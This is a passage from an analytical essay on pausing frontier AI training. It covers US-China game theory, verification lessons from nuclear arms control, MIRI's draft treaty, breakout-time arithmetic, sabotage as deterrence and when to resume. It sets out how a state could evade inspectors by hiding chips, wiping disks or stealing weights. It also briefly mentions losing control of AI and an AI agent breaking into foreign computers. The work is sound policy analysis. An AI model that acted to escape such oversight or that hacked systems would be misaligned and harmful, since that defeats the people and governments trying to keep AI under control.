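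That suspicion arose in June. Anthropic was the only company to receive the order, and the Department of War had designated it a supply-chain risk in February. Just Security reports speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, though the evidence does not establish this. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects more broadly that Amodei's plan devotes pages to controlling AI and none to controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also fears large companies with many lawyers would write the rules.

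The design of the rule can limit both dangers. The AI Futures Project notes that a limit on compute applies equally to every frontier company, and that a bribed official who ignored a violation would be easier to catch. A risk estimate depends on judgement, so a hostile government could choose assessors who disliked a particular company, and assessors may also be too friendly. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, claims that much of the AI safety field has financial or personal ties to Anthropic. A law could require assessors to disclose any such ties and exclude anyone who had recently worked for a company under review or held its shares.

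Congress could also require the authority to apply the same threshold to every company and to publish each order with its reasons, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. Each order could expire after 90 days unless a court or an independent board renewed it on fresh evidence. Expiry would make it harder for a government to turn an emergency order into a permanent ban. But it would also encourage a company to prepare its data and code and wait for the order to lapse, so the court or board would need to decide on renewal well before the last day.

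## Reaching an agreement between rival states

A national law can stop training only where that nation has power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect that even if the United States and China both paused, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down by itself, questions the assumption that China would overtake it, because only American companies can now produce a frontier model. But a government that fears its rival will hesitate to pause without knowing what the rival will do.

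### Which game the two states are playing

The payoffs used earlier for two companies can also describe two states: 3 each if both pause, 1 each if both continue, and 4 and 0 if only one continues. They leave out any danger from AI itself. Now suppose that losing control of AI would cost each state a further 20, whichever of them caused it. Let r be the chance of this if one state continues and s the chance if both do. The expected results are then:

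- both pause: 3 each
- one continues: 4 − 20r for that state, −20r for the one that paused
- both continue: 1 − 20s each

If both governments think the danger is small, say r = 2% and s = 3%, they face a prisoner's dilemma. The American result comes first in each cell.

| | China pauses | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 3, 3 | −0.4, 3.6 |
| **United States continues** | 3.6, −0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |

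Each state does better by continuing, whatever the other does. If both think the danger is greater, say r = 10% and s = 12%, the same formulas give an assurance game:

| | China pauses | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **United States continues** | 2, −2 | −1.4, −1.4 |

Now each state prefers to pause if its rival pauses and to continue if its rival continues. They could still race because neither trusts the other to pause.

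With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when r exceeds 5%, because continuing alone is then worth less than 3. If a second racer would add more than 5 percentage points to the danger, a state should pause even if its rival doesn't. The cost of 20 is invented, and for a government that put the cost at 100, the first threshold would be 1%. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task. A government that shared this view would either be in the assurance game or do better to pause whatever its rival did.

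American leaders mostly talk as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said in November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.) Vice President JD Vance was less definite. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that when he was asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In an assurance game, proof that China had paused would be reason enough for the United States to do the same, but in a prisoner's dilemma the United States would still gain by continuing.

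Beliefs about winning the race matter as much as beliefs about danger. An article in War on the Rocks considers a more modest deal, in which both countries declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. This could appeal to both if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, but a country that does expect that has a strong reason to hide its runs. The two governments may also disagree about which game they are in. If China thinks it is in an assurance game but knows that the United States is in a prisoner's dilemma, it will expect the Americans to continue and so will continue too.

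### What monitoring and repetition change

In the assurance game, a state has to decide how likely its rival is to pause. Let that probability be p. Pausing is the better choice if

3p − 2(1 − p) > 2p − 1.4(1 − p),

which is true when p is above 37.5%. Fairly weak evidence could therefore be enough. But an essay in Lawfare warns that coming second in an AI race could mean annihilation if a war broke out. If being left behind were worth −10 instead of −2, a state would need to be about 90% sure. The more a government fears falling behind, the better the verification it will require.

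In the prisoner's dilemma, monitoring helps because the two states interact repeatedly. Suppose they agree to pause for ten years, and each will resume training if it catches the other cheating. A state that cheats gains 0.6 a year while undetected (a payoff of 3.6 instead of 3) and loses 2.6 a year once both are racing (0.4 instead of 3). Over the ten years, it benefits only if its cheating stays secret for more than eight, so even slow inspectors could sustain the agreement.

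States may not have time to punish cheating on an AI pause. If a secret training run could give the cheating state a decisive lead within a year, the other state would have no later chance to retaliate, so inspectors must find the run before it gets that far. A fixed end date also weakens the threat of punishment. Neither state has anything to lose by cheating in the final year, and if both expect this, each is tempted to cheat the year before. A pause that ends when both states agree that a condition has been met avoids this problem, but it lets either state prolong the pause by withholding agreement.

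### What arms control teaches

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a test ban, with no treaty or inspectors in place. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing. Two days later it began a series of more than 50 explosions in just over two months, including the largest ever. The United States and Britain could detect the explosions but had not noticed the preparations. President Kennedy said the following March that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. An AI company could likewise prepare during a pause by collecting data, chips and algorithms, so verifiers need to watch for preparations as well as training.

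In 1963 the same three countries banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the others' territory. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven a year and the Soviets offered two or three. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but testing moved underground, and most American nuclear tests took place after it. A pause limited to data centres that satellites can see would likewise be easy to check, but developers would put more effort into small-scale research.

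Later treaties allowed inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after they had strengthened its verification rules. In 1988, each country's scientists measured an explosion at the other's test site to compare methods. Engineers from two rival states could similarly test AI monitoring equipment together before either government agrees to a limit.

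The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let American inspectors watch the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The inspectors measured what left each factory without needing to see the work inside. Network taps at the edge of a data centre apply the same principle to AI.

Will these methods carry over? *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI chips would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors managed. Governments would first need secure, affordable checks that protect secrets. They would also have to set up an incomplete inspection system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once leaders wanted a deal. This is encouraging about hardware, but AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways:

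- **Dual use.** A nuclear warhead has no civilian job. The chips that could train a forbidden model also serve hospitals and businesses, so governments cannot simply count and destroy them.
- **Private owners.** The superpowers owned their missiles. Companies own most AI data centres, and a government that signed an agreement would need domestic law to make them comply. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent, because its inspectors visit private chemical plants.
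- **Copying.** Inspectors can watch workers cut up a missile. They can't confirm that a company has deleted every copy of a model's weights, and a thief could send those weights abroad in hours.
- **Speed.** The 1974 treaty took 16 years to enter into force, while AI developers can produce several generations of models in one.

### A joint Chinese and Western paper

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November 2026 by twelve Chinese and Western researchers, describes how the United States and China might check each other's promises. It begins with past cooperation and then covers how to turn a broad goal into a claim that someone can test. For example, "Neither country will build more dangerous AI" is too vague to inspect, but inspectors could disprove the claim "No run above 10^25 FLOP took place at these 40 sites in March".

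The paper describes three complementary approaches. Broadly, oversight relies on people such as auditors and inspectors, proof relies on mathematical evidence that a calculation followed the rules, and infrastructure relies on the chips and data centres themselves. Oversight could start soonest but exposes the most secrets. Proof could protect secrets but cannot reveal an undeclared data centre. Infrastructure could provide continuous evidence if both sides trusted the equipment.

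Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that arrangements both sides can accept will need more research, testing and discussion with public authorities. They also discuss how China and the United States could develop the technology in a way that both trust, because neither is likely to rely on a device that the other designed alone. The scientific advisers to the United Nations heard expert estimates for building verification into hardware that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. They suggest that rivals could jointly build and guard neutral data centres for the most sensitive calculations. The main contribution of Shih and colleagues' paper may be political, since it gives Chinese and American officials a shared list of options signed by researchers from both sides, although it does not commit either government to anything.

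### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI has gone much further and written a treaty. Scher and colleagues published the draft in November 2025. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, and let people continue to use existing models. Its limits depend on the size of a run:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, and only listed training methods |
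| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10^23 FLOP added to an existing model | Forbidden |

The ban begins at one five-hundredth of the compute used in the largest training run with a published estimate. It would have made DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, illegal. Scher and colleagues defend a limit below the current frontier by pointing to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the leading navies to scrap dozens of large warships. To close a loophole in number formats, the draft requires developers to count either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

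Before a training run in the middle range, the developer would hand over its code, data and a compute estimate. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. A central technical body could examine saved copies of the model and order a halt if the model showed worrying abilities.

Any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen chips running at 40% of top speed would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so hardly anyone could train a forbidden model from scratch on an unmonitored cluster. The rule protects much less against smaller runs, because the same chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days and could add 10^23 FLOP of training to an existing model in about six months.

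The draft sets up two institutions. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, inspect sites and propose changes to the limits, which either country could veto. In an emergency, its director could change the limits immediately for 30 days. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, could accept inspections without signing, as it does for nuclear materials.

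Requiring consensus protects both powers but could also prevent the council from acting. The council must approve challenge inspections, so under the wording of Article III either country could apparently block an inspection of its own secret site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's executive council vote to stop it. In MIRI's scheme, the United States and China would also continue to investigate each other independently, which would make a refusal look suspicious but would not give inspectors access to the site.

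The most controversial part is a ban on research that advances frontier AI. Scher and colleagues argue that the ban is needed because better algorithms weaken any compute limit. If training efficiency keeps tripling every year, in less than six years a run of 10^24 FLOP would match today's largest published run, and eventually even home computers would be dangerous. This argument is strong if a pause must be long, but much weaker for a two-year pause, during which a run would become only nine times as effective.

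The draft may be hard to enforce, since Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates suggest that satellites would miss most sites capable of breaking its limits. China might also refuse to sign, because American companies would keep their better models and Salib argues that China would reject permanent second place. Scher and colleagues concede that under their plan the United States would lose its technological lead, investors would be hurt and secrets could leak. Some people fear that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence might otherwise leave one to ten individuals in control. They also say that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages. AI Frontiers offers a less drastic alternative,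 in which inspectors in both countries' laboratories would enforce whatever limits the two governments choose.

### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks. In May 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had decided to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that the White House at first issued no matching statement. After Xi visited Washington in September, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI" in place of "AI".

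The incident channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. The channel would help during an emergency like the Hugging Face attack, but neither side would have to report a training run that goes as planned, because that isn't an incident.

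The dialogue was due to meet in November, but it is unclear whether it did. On 10 or 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this. Such a promise is also harder to check than a limit on training. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that detailed rules for AI in weapons would face severe political obstacles, because each side would have to let the other examine its weapons.

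Trump said after the summit that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but he ruled out any that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Meanwhile, his government was tightening limits on China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

China's official statements favour cooperation and human control of AI. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In September, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Neither statement mentions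 stopping training. Earlier in September, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology. Chinese officials who believe this will probably distrust an American proposal for a pause.

Other countries have tried to involve more governments. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched a call for common safety standards and possibly a new United Nations institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists 22 leaders who support it, but not Trump or Xi. According to BetaKit, six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have signed a later declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies promise to allow some independent testing, give early warnings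 and shut down systems that go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed, and nobody has explained how to enforce the promises.

Britain wants the G20 group of major economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposes human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment and public benefit, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The plan needs American and Chinese approval. Summarising a Politico analysis, enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* predicts little progress when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in December.

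In September the G20's members, including China and Russia, backed American guidelines that advise governments not to create new regulators for AI. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* says that the leaders were due to adopt these "Carolina Principles" at the December summit. The principles aren't binding, but governments that follow them would be unlikely to support an inspectorate. Britain's timetable is also slow for an industry that trains new models every few months.

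As of early December 2026, no national government appears to have proposed a pause in frontier training. Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that the British plan does not aim to stop AI development. The Finnish and Norwegian declaration does not explicitly call for even a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Individual politicians have gone further. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote that Congress must urgently "pause advanced AI development" and ban superintelligence.

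## Responding to a violation and ending the pause

Detection is little use if the violator can finish the forbidden model before anyone reacts. The relevant measure is breakout time, the time a violator needs to go from starting forbidden training to gaining a decisive result. A pause deters cheating only if

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear arms control. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb, up from an estimated two to three months. Breakout time is harder to predict for AI because a model that is halfway to a dangerous ability may speed up research on its successor, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help anyone enrich the rest.

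### How breakout time shrinks

Suppose a violator has hidden 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a concealed site of this size. To repeat the largest training run with a published estimate, the chips would need

5 × 10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about 1,450 days.

If better algorithms make training three times as efficient every year, a run that starts one year into the pause takes about 480 days to reach the same result, and one that starts after two years takes about 160. If inspectors need 90 days to notice the site and 30 to confirm what it is doing, and governments need another 60 to act, the full response takes 180 days. That is fast enough to stop a run that starts when the pause does, but too slow for one that starts more than about 23 months later.

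The tripling is the figure Scher and colleagues use, based on Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly the necessary compute halves. That estimate had a range of 5 to 14 months, which makes a large difference:

| Necessary compute halves every | Gain per year | Breakout after 2 years | Breakout after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 52 days | 2 days |
| 7.6 months | 3 times | 161 days | 18 days |
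| 8 months | 2.8 times | 181 days | 23 days |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 441 days | 134 days |

A pause would probably slow these gains, though AI models that do research could speed them up again. Progress is also uneven. According to Scher and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. A similar discovery would immediately cut the violator's 1,450 days to 200.

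A research ban could slow the decline considerably. If it cut research effort to 10%, the upper end of Scher's guess, and progress slowed in proportion, one year's gains would take ten years. Breakout would then still take about 480 days after a decade. Progress would probably slow by less than that, since a tenth of the researchers can usually make more than a tenth of the discoveries.

A violator could also finish sooner by stealing a frontier model's weights. Improving the stolen model might need only a tenth of the compute, so training would take 145 days even at the start of the pause. If efficiency keeps tripling, a violator could also save time by waiting. Training for 11 months after a 16-month wait would produce the result after 27 months, instead of the 48 needed if training began immediately. Inspectors would also have much less time to notice the run.

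Governments can lengthen breakout time by reducing the number of chips or deleting the strongest existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states decommissioned existing AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft agreement leaves this step out so that people can keep using today's models.

### Why an agreement weakens over time

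Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock*. A leader and a follower agree to pause for 36 months, and the model then works in five steps:

1. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and by copying the leader. When the leader stops, less and less remains to copy, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.
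2. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing capacity doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later therefore catches up faster. It needs 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two.
3. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own training.
4. Inspectors discover a secret advance at some average rate. A shorter window requires a higher rate to make cheating unattractive.
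5. A higher rate costs more. Once monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement, that country would rather race.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats undetected. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, both countries race and it gets 1. With p as the chance of catching it, cheating doesn't pay if

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

which is true when p is at least 32%. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing. At the price Gan assumes, this pays for enough monitoring only if the window is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9.

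| Terms | Cooperation is possible until month |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer and so more valuable to both countries. The model stops applying at month 31.8, but cooperation does not fail then. Only 4.2 months of the pause remain at that point, so the leader will restart on schedule before a cheating follower can catch up.

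These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. A 32% chance of detection deters only a government that weighs the odds as he assumes, and a government that cheats anyway would go undetected 68% of the time.

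Other assumptions affect the dates even more. The basic example assumes fairly mild dangers, but Gan's simulation of the race itself gives an 80% chance of catastrophe. With that figure, the leader would at first rather stay paused than answer a violation by racing, so its threat to race is not credible. Cooperation is then possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The model also treats being overtaken as decisive, but in Gan's simulation a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. If both countries accumulate chips and monitoring gets no cheaper, an agreement becomes harder to sustain even though neither has visibly gained on the other.

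### From a question to an embargo

Research on verification covers how to detect violations in much more detail than how to respond to them. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection. Scher and colleagues propose starting with diplomacy and sanctions, and would allow countries to escalate to disrupting a dangerous project. The table gives a fuller sequence of responses, with roughly estimated times.

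| Response | Time to take effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Days | The violator can lie |
| Special inspection | Days to weeks | The violator can refuse |
| Suspended benefits, such as access to shared research | Weeks | A hidden site may not need them |
| Chip embargo | Months to years | Existing chips keep running |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Months to years | They also hurt the countries that impose them |
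| Resuming one's own training | Weeks to months | It ends the pause without stopping the violator |
| Sabotage | Hours to months | The violator may retaliate |

Many alarms will have innocent causes, such as a clerical error or a batch of broken chips, so it makes sense to ask the suspected state for an explanation first. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer such a request. If the answer is unconvincing, inspectors should visit the suspect site. Baker and colleagues suggest combining satellite images with inspections of suspect sites, and checking data centres for hidden rooms while they are being built.

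Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can keep inspectors out of a site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country. Ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 servers weighing 130 kg each, which would be difficult to move unnoticed in that time. But the operators could easily erase the disks, so inspectors should treat a recently wiped cluster as evidence in itself.

A state may also refuse an inspection, as North Korea did in 1993 when it rejected a special inspection of two suspected nuclear waste sites. It then announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb. An AI agreement could state in advance that refusing an inspection counts as a violation, so that governments don't spend months of a short response window arguing about it.

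The economic measures work too slowly to stop the example run once its breakout time has fallen to 160 days. They are more useful for deterring a state beforehand or preventing a small hidden project from growing. Governments can at least impose them quickly. The 2015 Iran agreement allowed any participant to bring back United Nations sanctions 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. The United States and China would find it much harder to impose sanctions on each other than on a smaller state, because their economies are larger and more closely connected.

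Resuming training in response to a violation protects the other party's position but does not stop the forbidden run. The threat to resume is credible only if the party can restart quickly, with its data, code and staff ready. Those preparations look much like preparations for cheating, so inspectors should know about them from the start. For a minor violation, the other party could resume training only up to the level the violator had reached, which would punish the violator without ending the agreement.

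### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Sabotage could stop a training run that violates the pause. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states will disable any AI project that could give one of them lasting dominance. It calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

They argue that a state falling behind will act before its rival's project succeeds, because a far superior AI would threaten its survival whether or not the rival could control it. Hackers or bribed employees can quietly corrupt a training run, and open cyberattacks can disable a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missiles remain a last resort, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider probably unnecessary. Moving a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and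 bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Since every government can foresee all this, none should attempt to gain dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrence already exists and needs no treaty. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of secret work. But the threat of sabotage could also support a verified pause. A state that fears an attack has good reason to admit inspectors who can confirm that its data centres are only serving customers.

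Critics, including analysts at the research institute RAND, question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas with AI a government would have to attack first, relying on intelligence about what another country's computers are doing. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of starting a breakout in any year, and intelligence agencies detect 90% of breakouts but also raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. They would then raise a correct alarm in 1.8% of all years and a false one in 4.9%, so nearly three-quarters of alarms would be false.

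The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because they believed it had weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors found no stockpiles afterwards. A similar error about a data centre in China or the United States could start a war between nuclear powers.

Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it creates other misunderstandings. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without errors, which helps to hide an attack. For the same reason, a nervous government could mistake its own engineers' errors for a rival's sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reduce these dangers by agreeing on what each level of escalation means, building large data centres far from cities and improving cyber weapons so that states don't need to use missiles. These precautions would do more to limit the damage from an attack than to reduce the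 risk of a false alarm.

Sabotage also speeds up only the response to a violation, not its detection. Nobody can bomb or hack 10,000 hidden chips before finding them, and by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. In Gan's model, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing the best human scientists, but it covers the second half of that distance in about three months.

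The AI Futures Project proposes a less violent alternative in Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents it as a wish list, not a prediction. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would hold kill switches for the other's new computers, or both would build their new data centres in third countries, such as Mongolia for the Americans and Canada for the Chinese. If the agreement collapsed, each could destroy the other's new computing capacity without killing anyone. A false alarm would still be extremely expensive, and a hacker who gained control of a switch could cause one deliberately.

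The plan's supporters estimate that about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large data centres that governments could declare. The kill switches would not reach the remaining 1%, which would be about 200,000 of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count. A single violator with all of these chips could repeat the largest published training run in 72 days, but they are almost certainly scattered among many owners.

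### Deciding when to resume

Even if nobody cheats, the parties must still decide when to resume training. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous models. Leaders might also want answers to unemployment and the concentration of power. These aims are reasonable, but two governments could argue indefinitely about whether they had met them. The second column lists some conditions that are easier to test.

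| Aim | A condition someone could test |
|---|---|
| Safety methods work | One team builds dangerous faults into models, and another finds nearly all of them |
| Models are secure | Professional attackers fail to copy the weights for a year |
| Models resist misuse | Outside testers cannot get useful help with a biological weapon |
| Inspectors are ready | A team given monitored chips fails to hide a training run on them |

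Passing such tests would show that the methods work on existing models but could not prove that they will work on stronger ones, so experts would still have to judge the remaining risk.

The conditions also take time to meet. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might not be long enough. In Gan's basic example, cooperation lasts 19 months. A pause that waits for a years-long record of success would therefore need both cheaper monitoring and limits on research or chip production.

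Some people hope that AI models could do the safety research, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early models might not be able to solve the problems quickly, and that researchers would have trouble confirming that the models could be trusted with the work.

Developers should not make the final decision on ending the pause, because they profit from resuming. A scientific panel with members from both countries could publish whether each test had been passed, and the governments could then decide how much risk to accept. The governments would need to agree in advance on what happens if they disagree. If the pause lapses by default, the government more eager to resume can end it by stalling, and if it continues by default, the more reluctant government can prolong it the same way. One compromise would keep the pause in force between fixed review dates but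 allow a small increase in the limit if the panel found that the models had passed every test.

### The jump after a pause

Opponents of a pause warn of an overhang, a stock of unused chips and new methods that would make AI advance suddenly once training resumed. How large this jump could be depends on which activities continue during the pause. The table shows how many times more effective the largest possible training run would become, assuming that computing capacity doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, and that training efficiency triples every year.

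| Length of pause | Chips and methods both improve | Only chips increase | Only methods improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 years | 144 | 16 | 9 |
| 3 years | 1,728 | 64 | 27 |

For comparison, GPT-4 used roughly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, according to Epoch's estimates. The table's figures are probably too high, because companies that cannot train models would buy fewer chips and methods would improve more slowly. Even so, a long pause that restricted only training runs could end with a larger step than the industry has ever taken.

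The historical evidence on overhangs is mixed. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for overhangs in other technologies and concluded there were none. A reader replied that progress in many technologies depends on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, while progress in AI may depend on computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. This is a strong objection to applying the result to AI. The Soviet nuclear tests of 1961 also look like a partial counterexample, since the military had clearly stored up designs.

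In Gan's simulation, chips keep accumulating during the pause, so progress jumps when it ends. After a 36-month pause, the leader needs only 3.6 months to make progress that would otherwise have taken 18, so the pause delays the final result by less than 22 months.

Whether this makes the pause worthless depends on how people use the time. In the same simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and uses all its compute to serve customers, the chance falls only to 71%. If it instead moves the compute from capability research to safety research, the chance falls to 29%. Gan assumed, rather than measured, how much safety research helps. He also assumed that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. His results still suggest that the overhang is a much better argument against an idle pause than against one that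 produces safety research.

Limits on chip production would remove most of the hardware part of the jump. Barnett and colleagues noted in 2025 that computing capacity for AI was expected to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. They consider a halt in production relatively easy to verify, because a shut factory is visible and uses little power. If computing capacity in Gan's model stayed constant during the pause and grew again only afterwards, the leader would need the full 18 months after restarting.

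AI methods would keep improving during a halt in chip production. Barnett and colleagues think such a halt could delay dangerous AI by decades, even without limits on research or existing chips. This seems too optimistic if efficiency triples every year, because existing chips would become about 240 times as effective in five years. Governments would also have to count chips stored in warehouses, because their owners could install them as soon as the pause ended.

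A staged restart would deal with whatever overhang remained. For example, the rules could let the largest permitted run triple in size and then require three months of outside testing before the next increase. A 64-fold increase in chips would then take four steps, or about a year, to come into use. A limit in FLOP would not account for gains from better methods, so each step should also depend on the test results, and the parties should agree beforehand which results would stop the next one. Both countries would need to begin on the same date, with inspectors still in place. The inspectors' work would become harder, because a run that breaks the new limit looks very similar to a permitted one.
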